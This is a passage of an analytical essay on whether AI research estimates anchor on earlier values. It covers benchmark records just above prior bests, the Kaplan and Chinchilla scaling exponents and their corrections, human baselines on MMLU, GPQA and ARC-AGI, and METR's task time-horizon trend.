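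Some data already exist for testing whether there is a shortage of benchmark results just below the previous record. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) uses 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 benchmarks, but every record is above the previous one by definition, so records alone can't reveal such a shortage. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses 119 hand-labelled comparisons from 14 language-processing papers, including some in which the new model didn't score higher, but that is a small sample.

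Small improvements are also common for innocent reasons. On SWE-bench Verified, the median rise in the top score in 2025 was 0.8 points, or four more tasks out of 500. Bunching could explain this, but so could close competition among many teams, which usually leaves the leader only slightly ahead of the runner-up.

Teams may also start from the same code. *The Tracking Machine Learning challenge* (2019) describes a 2018 contest to reconstruct particle tracks. Many entries scored between 20% and 25%, because the organisers' starter program scored 22%. A second group formed between 50% and 60% after participants shared better code. If researchers build on the best published method and improve it slightly, their scores will be just above the previous best, even if nobody stopped when they reached a target.

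A good test would therefore include results above and below the record that stood when each team finished its work, then rerun the models that narrowly beat it. Their average lead should hold up if the improvements were small but real, whereas many would fall below the old record if the teams had stopped after a lucky run. The reruns would need several new random seeds, and new tasks if the developers had tuned their models on the benchmark.

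Some leaderboard designs discourage narrow victories. *The Ladder* (2015) proposed releasing a new score to a contestant only if it was a statistically significant improvement on that contestant's previous best, which makes it harder to climb through small lucky gains. The leaderboard in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), where AI agents work on open mathematical problems, requires a minimum margin over the current leader. On a noisy benchmark, a margin larger than the run-to-run variation would make lucky records rarer, but it would also give developers a new target slightly above the old one.

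## AI estimates that are treated as constants

The record on a popular benchmark rarely lasts long, but some numbers in AI research stay in use for years. Developers use a scaling exponent to decide how large a model to train. Papers compare one new model after another with the same human score. Forecasters extrapolate from METR's estimate of how quickly the tasks AI can complete are getting longer.

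These estimates resemble physical constants more than a new model's score does. People expect them to hold from one model to the next, and measuring them again takes hundreds of training runs or many hours of paid expert time. Most later researchers know the first published value, and few can afford to check it. These conditions would favour anchoring if the quantity stayed fixed.

### The compute-optimal exponent

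A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The computing needed, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. Scaling studies train many models and look for the size that gives the lowest loss, or prediction error, at each level of computing. The best size follows a power law:

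N ∝ C^a

If the exponent a is 0.5, a model trained with ten times as much computing should be 3.2 times as large and use 3.2 times as much text. If a is 0.73, the model should be 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an estimate that the best model size grows as training compute raised to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and got an exponent of about 0.50. They then used their result to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A developer using a thousand times more compute would make the model 155 times larger by the first estimate and 32 times larger by the second.

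Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a small model of 8 layers and width 512 has about 25 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in the table. A model of 32 layers and width 4,096 has 6.4 billion in its layers and only 0.2 billion in the table. The larger model has about 130 times as many parameters in total, but about 260 times as many if the table is left out. Leaving out the table therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does, especially among the small models Kaplan's team studied.

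*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced another of Kaplan's fits, with an exponent of 0.88, by copying the original training setup. That setup raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 50-million-parameter model would finish training after 1 billion tokens, before this warm-up ended. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that all the corrections together lower the exponent from 0.88 to about 0.50.

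Pearce and Song's search for corrections ended at the newer published value, which looks a little like the stopping rule. But they also simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's way of counting parameters, at Kaplan's small scale, and got exponents close to his. That result would be unlikely if they had merely stumbled on a set of changes that gave an exponent of 0.50.

### An interval fifty times too narrow

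Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. Two gave values close to 0.50. In the third, they fitted a formula to all the runs at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss and the exponent a equals β/(α + β). They got 0.454, with a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph. Their fit gave 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.018, so an 80% interval would be roughly 0.05 wide, fifty times as wide as the published one. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, Hoffmann's team would have needed about 600,000 runs to get an interval as narrow as the one they published, and they probably had fewer than 500.

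The cause was that Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The software that searches for the best fit stops when further steps improve it too little. Averaging made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the search stopped early. To calculate the interval, the team repeated the fit on random resamples of the runs, but each repeat barely moved from its starting point, so the answers were nearly identical. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the graph and got an interval 0.045 wide, around a central value of 0.50.

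The 2022 paper already contained a clue to the fault. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla with 20. Under the stopping rule, a third result that clashed with the first two should have led to more checking, which might well have exposed the fault, but Hoffmann's team published the discrepant value instead.

The worst set of physical constants in Henrion and Fischhoff's study had error bars about four times too small, so a factor of fifty is extreme. Physicists' overconfidence seems to have come largely from systematic errors that no formula covers. But in the AI estimate, the random error itself was miscalculated, and outsiders could detect this from the number of runs.

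Besiroglu and colleagues' own interval has a problem more like the physicists', because it covers chance variation in which runs they had but not the choice of fitting method. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted 217 Chinchilla runs in several other ways and got exponents from 0.557 to 0.567. These are 2.5 to 3 standard errors above 0.513, even though the data came from the same experiments. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) similarly found that fitted values usually depend on the range of data included.

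### Where the exponent stands

Refitting old runs is not a new measurement. Czech and colleagues also collected exponents from studies that trained their own models, including these for ordinary language models:

| Study | Training text | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | OpenWebText2 | 0.73 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | MassiveText | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | Early in-house data | 0.450 |
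| DeepSeek, 2024 | Later in-house data | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | OpenWebText2 | 0.578 |
| xLSTM, 2025 | Web text | 0.575 |
| OLMo, 2025 | Web text | 0.458 |

The published exponent jumped from Kaplan's 0.73 to about 0.5, rather than drifting down gradually, and has stayed in that region. The five values published after Hoffmann's don't cluster suspiciously around it. Their standard deviation is 0.06, about three times the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for a single study. Five results are too few to rule out a weak pull toward 0.5, and the studies may not have measured the same thing.

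DeepSeek's three values suggest that the exponent depends on the text. On OpenWebText2, the dataset Kaplan's team used, DeepSeek got 0.578. The choice of text may therefore explain some of the difference between Kaplan and Hoffmann, but probably not most of it. Outside ordinary language modelling, the exponent varies more, from 0.37 for one image model to 0.78 for one protein model.

Shared methods could also explain why the later estimates are all fairly close to 0.5. DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used a procedure that fits a parabola to the loss for each amount of computing and takes its lowest point as the best model size. The real curve isn't quite a parabola, and Czech and colleagues found that the method gave the wrong best size even on simulated data without noise, unless model size and the amount of text affected the loss symmetrically. On data from Meta's Llama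 3, it overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%, which would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is less secure than the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla runs and got an exponent of 0.51, very close to the original, but an optimal ratio of 36.4 ± 2.1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still gives 20, but warns that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and that it comes from training runs and doesn't follow neatly from the fitted formula.

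### Human scores on benchmarks

A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark's tasks. It depends on who took the test, how long they had and what they could look up. Papers often draw it as a horizontal line across a graph of improving models, which makes it look like a constant.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two figures for human accuracy in their original paper on MMLU, the 57-subject test. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated the better-known figure, 89.8% for experts, from the scores of people at the 95th percentile on the exams that had supplied the questions, rather than by giving anyone the whole test. Where they had no such scores, they made an educated guess. When Google announced in 2023 that Gemini Ultra had outperformed human experts with 90.0%, it was comparing a measurement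 with this estimate, so the 0.2-point lead means very little.

GPQA measured human accuracy using 61 contractors, with two experts and three skilled non-experts answering each question. On the full set, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, although the non-experts could search the web and typically spent over half an hour per question. The experts scored 81% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, but that figure is too high to use as a baseline, since those questions were chosen largely because the experts got them right. In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions again and reported a score of 69.7%. Its announcement didn't say how many experts took part. The drop of more than 11 points is what one would expect from removing the selection effect, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's testers leaned toward any earlier figure.

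Researchers have re-measured human performance more thoroughly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues found that people solved an average of 83.8% of 40 puzzles from the training set. In 2024, LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people across all 800 public puzzles and found averages of 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder evaluation set. Most of the gap between 83.8% and 64.2% comes from the change in puzzles. Comparing 83.8% with 76.2% is fairer, though the two studies still used different samples of puzzles and people.

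The MMLU figure went unchallenged for years because people reused it, and the other two figures changed when somebody tested new people, so none of these histories resembles that of the speed of light in the 1930s.

To repeat a human baseline properly, a team needs a description of the original test, which is often missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those included a score. One report stated a time limit for the people it tested, and one gave the screen resolution. A person who can't read a small label on a chart will score lower, so a later team with better screens would get a higher baseline without correcting any mistake. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications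 they had and how their test differed from the model's.

### How fast AI tasks are getting longer

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates this by testing the model on many tasks, mostly programming, and fitting a curve to its success rate at different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up since 2024. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the doubling time more exactly as 212 days, and as 213 days for the 80% time horizon.

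Later estimates depend heavily on which models they include. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them:

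| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row shows no apparent change, but both estimates use the same old figures for the oldest models, which METR had not retested. The second row shows a clear revision. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid, but 20% is the reduction in doubling time. The rate of progress rose by about 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings per year.

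METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It thinks the new tasks measure a slightly different quantity. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

Most of the new horizons lie within the old intervals, but as METR notes, this is weaker confirmation than it sounds. The intervals allow for the variation from choosing an entirely new set of tasks, even though about two-thirds of the new collection came from the old one. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, this moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and GPT-4o's from 9 minutes to 6. METR nevertheless attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

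A long-run average can conceal faster recent growth even if nobody is anchoring on earlier values. Suppose time horizons doubled every 210 days for five years and then every 105 days for one year. The average doubling time over all six years would be 180 days. A researcher who recalculated the average each month during the last year would see it fall slowly from 210. She might seem reluctant to abandon the old value, even though her arithmetic was correct. The gradual fall in published doubling times is therefore no sign of anchoring. Real acceleration is also plausible, because Epoch AI found it in three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics. However, one of these was METR's own time horizon.

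### How secure the horizon estimates are

The horizons are very uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that large claims about AI progress have rested on only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It still got a horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

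METR (2026) reported in March fixing a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. The correction hardly affects the growth rate. A doubling time of 131 days means about 8.4 doublings in three years. Lowering the final value by 20% removes only a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 136 days.

Outside analysts have also found the growth rate more stable than the horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted the data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It got a doubling time of 4.3 months (about 131 days), with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. It also found that several growth curves fit the data about equally well.

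ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it averages only the successful attempts. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, correcting them moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope.

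If errors in the human task times grow with task length, they change the slope of the trend in AI time horizons. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, though he couldn't test this without more data. If so, METR underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional, and therefore how fast horizons are growing. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January collection and estimated the rest. Outside reanalyses usually reuse these times, so their agreement with METR is only weak evidence that the times are right.

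Equal doublings may also not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty increases steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

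METR's procedure leaves some room for anchoring. Its staff choose a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks before the main test, which limits their freedom, but they can still repair tasks and rescore suspicious runs afterwards. Someone who expected a new model to fall on the trend line might check a surprising result more carefully. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, and the March correction lowered that to about 12 hours. Extrapolating the seven-month trend from Opus 4.5 gives about 6 hours, so the trend can't have constrained either estimate very tightly.

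### A forecast that began with the trend

Published growth rates can also influence predictions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. She knew growth might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

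Cotra's account sounds like anchoring, but the published trend was real evidence and a sensible starting point. The forecast also depends heavily on which trend is used. If Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.8 hours is the starting point in late November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 20 hours by the end of 2026. The 165-day doubling time for models since 2023, measured on the old tasks, gives 26 hours, and the revised 131 days gives 40 hours. Cotra's median was close to the 26-hour projection, and METR published the revised rate two weeks after her forecast.

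The result that changed her mind was also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A single forecast can't show whether the forecaster anchored or made reasonable use of the data available in January. An experiment could test this by giving all forecasters the same data on individual models, but telling half of them that the published doubling time was 212 days and the other half that it was 131 days.
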